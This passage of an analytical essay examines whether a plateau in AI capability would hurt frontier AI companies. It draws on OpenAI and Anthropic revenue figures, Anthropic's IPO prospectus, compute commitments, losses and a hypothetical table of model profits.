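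Moore's argument is therefore a problem for a frontier company only if there are few valuable tasks that current models can't do, or if the next few models won't be able to do them either. Data on token use can't show whether either is true, although they do show that many buyers already choose models well below the best.

An older version of the same argument shows why Ball is sceptical. In November 2024, Gartner analyst Chandrasekaran told Tech Brew that existing models were "far beyond the use cases" of the companies he spoke to. He said he had never met a chief information officer who wanted a model with 10 trillion parameters rather than 8 trillion. His clients wanted lower costs, fewer errors and models suited to their own field. Two years later, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the company's faster growth to demand for its newer models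 and business products.

Bloomberg, as Dina reports, also credited aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents for the growth. Newer models were often cheaper and more accurate, so Chandrasekaran's clients got much of what they wanted. This makes it hard to say how much of the growth came from capability alone.

### Sales follow the lead more than the frontier

A frontier company can lose sales while AI progresses quickly if its rivals progress faster. Dina gives third-quarter revenue and recent growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are enough to calculate their earlier revenue.

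| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.2 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Anthropic's growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects Anthropic's slowdown with a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He writes that users disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Meanwhile, the record on Epoch AI's index kept rising, from 162.5 in June to 169 in September, so investors could not have predicted Anthropic's slowdown from a chart of the frontier.

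The timing of OpenAI's growth fits this explanation. The company told investors that it ended September with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion. If that figure is September's revenue multiplied by twelve, OpenAI brought in about $4.2 billion in September, the month it released Astra, and averaged about $2.9 billion a month in July and August. But annualised figures can be unreliable. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors only a month before.

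An investor could read the totals as either a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on how they measure growth. The two companies' combined quarterly growth slowed from about 75 percent in the second quarter to 48 percent in the third, but they added more dollars in the third quarter ($8.7 billion) than in the second ($7.8 billion). The totals are approximate because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

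In April 2026, shares of OpenAI's investors and partners, including Nvidia and Oracle, fell after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets, according to Index.vn. OpenAI had fallen short of its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It had also missed several monthly revenue targets, partly because it was losing customers to Anthropic, and executives worried about whether it could pay for future computing contracts. The shares fell because of these financial problems, even though OpenAI's models were still improving and set a new company record on Epoch AI's index that same month.

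In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's lead potentially "fleeting", noting that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), which includes 93 pages of risk factors, 88 in all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company says its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence. A plateau could therefore hurt Anthropic even if every existing customer stayed, because its strategy relies on selling a better product than its rivals.

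The prospectus also shows why the last step of the pessimistic argument matters. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic fails to meet certain obligations, it could trigger defaults on others and lose access to computing power. The company admits that it has underestimated its computing needs before, but overestimating them would leave it paying for idle equipment.

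At the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, the $750 billion in commitments equals about eleven years of revenue. Dujmovic, in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, cites an August Reuters report that the expected share price was based on the company's projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. At that level, the commitments would equal less than four years of revenue.

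Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 15 percent a quarter from its third-quarter pace to reach the projected $195 billion in 2028. It grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, so growth could slow considerably and revenue could still reach that figure. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, however, the 2028 total would be only about a third of the projection. How much strain that would cause depends on when the payments fall due.

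Anthropic is in reasonable financial health for now. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, and its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent. Mowshowitz adds that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. An apparent $80 billion loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares rose in value. Mowshowitz also calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

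In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors are therefore betting that AI can speed up AI research faster than the research gets harder, which is disputed.

Outside analysts have mostly focused on other risks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes names computing power and energy as the biggest hurdles, followed by keeping customers' trust. In a scorecard written before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) wanted to see a credible plan to use several computing suppliers after 2029. Dujmovic asks whether the government will allow Anthropic to profit from its growth. Any of these problems could limit revenue even while benchmark scores kept rising.

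### What OpenAI told investors

OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaked documents. The Wall Street Journal saw the third-quarter results and described the company as far from profitable in a story that the Hindustan Times also ran, as *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (2026). The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

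The adjusted figure excludes the cost of the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which was $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that cost raises the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. 金融界 also cautions that an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company uses up.

OpenAI had planned to lose money for years, so a loss on this scale doesn't show that its models have stalled. In 2025 the company expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030, according to documents described in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). But the plan depends on investors continuing to fund the losses. If they came to believe that the models had plateaued, they could stop before anyone knew whether they were right.

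### How a plateau could raise profits

Much of OpenAI's loss comes from developing the next model, so a plateau could make the company more profitable. In 2025, according to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on delivering its products and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which together roughly equal its $13 billion of revenue. The rest of its $34 billion in spending, about $21 billion, went to research, administration and other costs, including $10.6 billion in research spending paid to Microsoft. If OpenAI had done no research and kept the same revenue, it would have come close to breaking even before administrative costs.

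No single company can safely stop research, because its customers would leave for better models. If every developer hit a plateau, that threat would disappear, and they could all cut research and sell each model for longer.

Whether they would then make money depends on what happens to prices. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, and consider how much it earns each month after running costs.

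| Situation | Months on sale | Earnings per month | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, small lead | 6 | $100 million | −$400 million |
| Fast progress, large lead | 6 | $250 million | +$500 million |
| Plateau, rivals stay behind | 18 | $100 million | +$800 million |
| Plateau, rivals catch up and cut prices | 18 | $40 million | −$280 million |

The last row describes a serious possibility. Several models caught up with GPT-4 in the year when the frontier hardly moved, and open-weight models are not far behind today's leaders. A long plateau would let anyone sell a model nearly as good as the best one, at a price close to the cost of running it.

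Fast progress can also destroy profits. A company's lead typically lasts only weeks, and prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new score, so a company that spends billions to reach that score has little time to charge extra. Customers benefit from the falling prices, but the company's investors may not.

In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), the columnist Jason Bloomberg warns that AI companies could face diseconomies of scale, meaning that their average cost per unit would rise as they grow. Traditional software costs almost nothing to copy, and cloud companies lowered their costs per server as they grew. He thinks investors wrongly assume that AI will follow the same pattern. The figures so far don't support his view, since OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell as its sales grew and the price of a given benchmark score is dropping quickly.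 His concern would be more justified if customers kept moving to models that use far more compute per task.

Anthropic responds to the threat from followers by saying that it can train models more cheaply than they can. In a passage Willison quotes, the company says its gains in training efficiency, or "compute multipliers," compound, so two fourfold improvements would make training 16 times as efficient.

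With such an advantage, Anthropic could stay ahead for the same money if progress continued, or match its rivals' models at a lower training cost if progress stopped. A method is easier to copy than a data centre, and a researcher who knows the method can take it to a competitor, though Anthropic says the advantage is hard to replicate.
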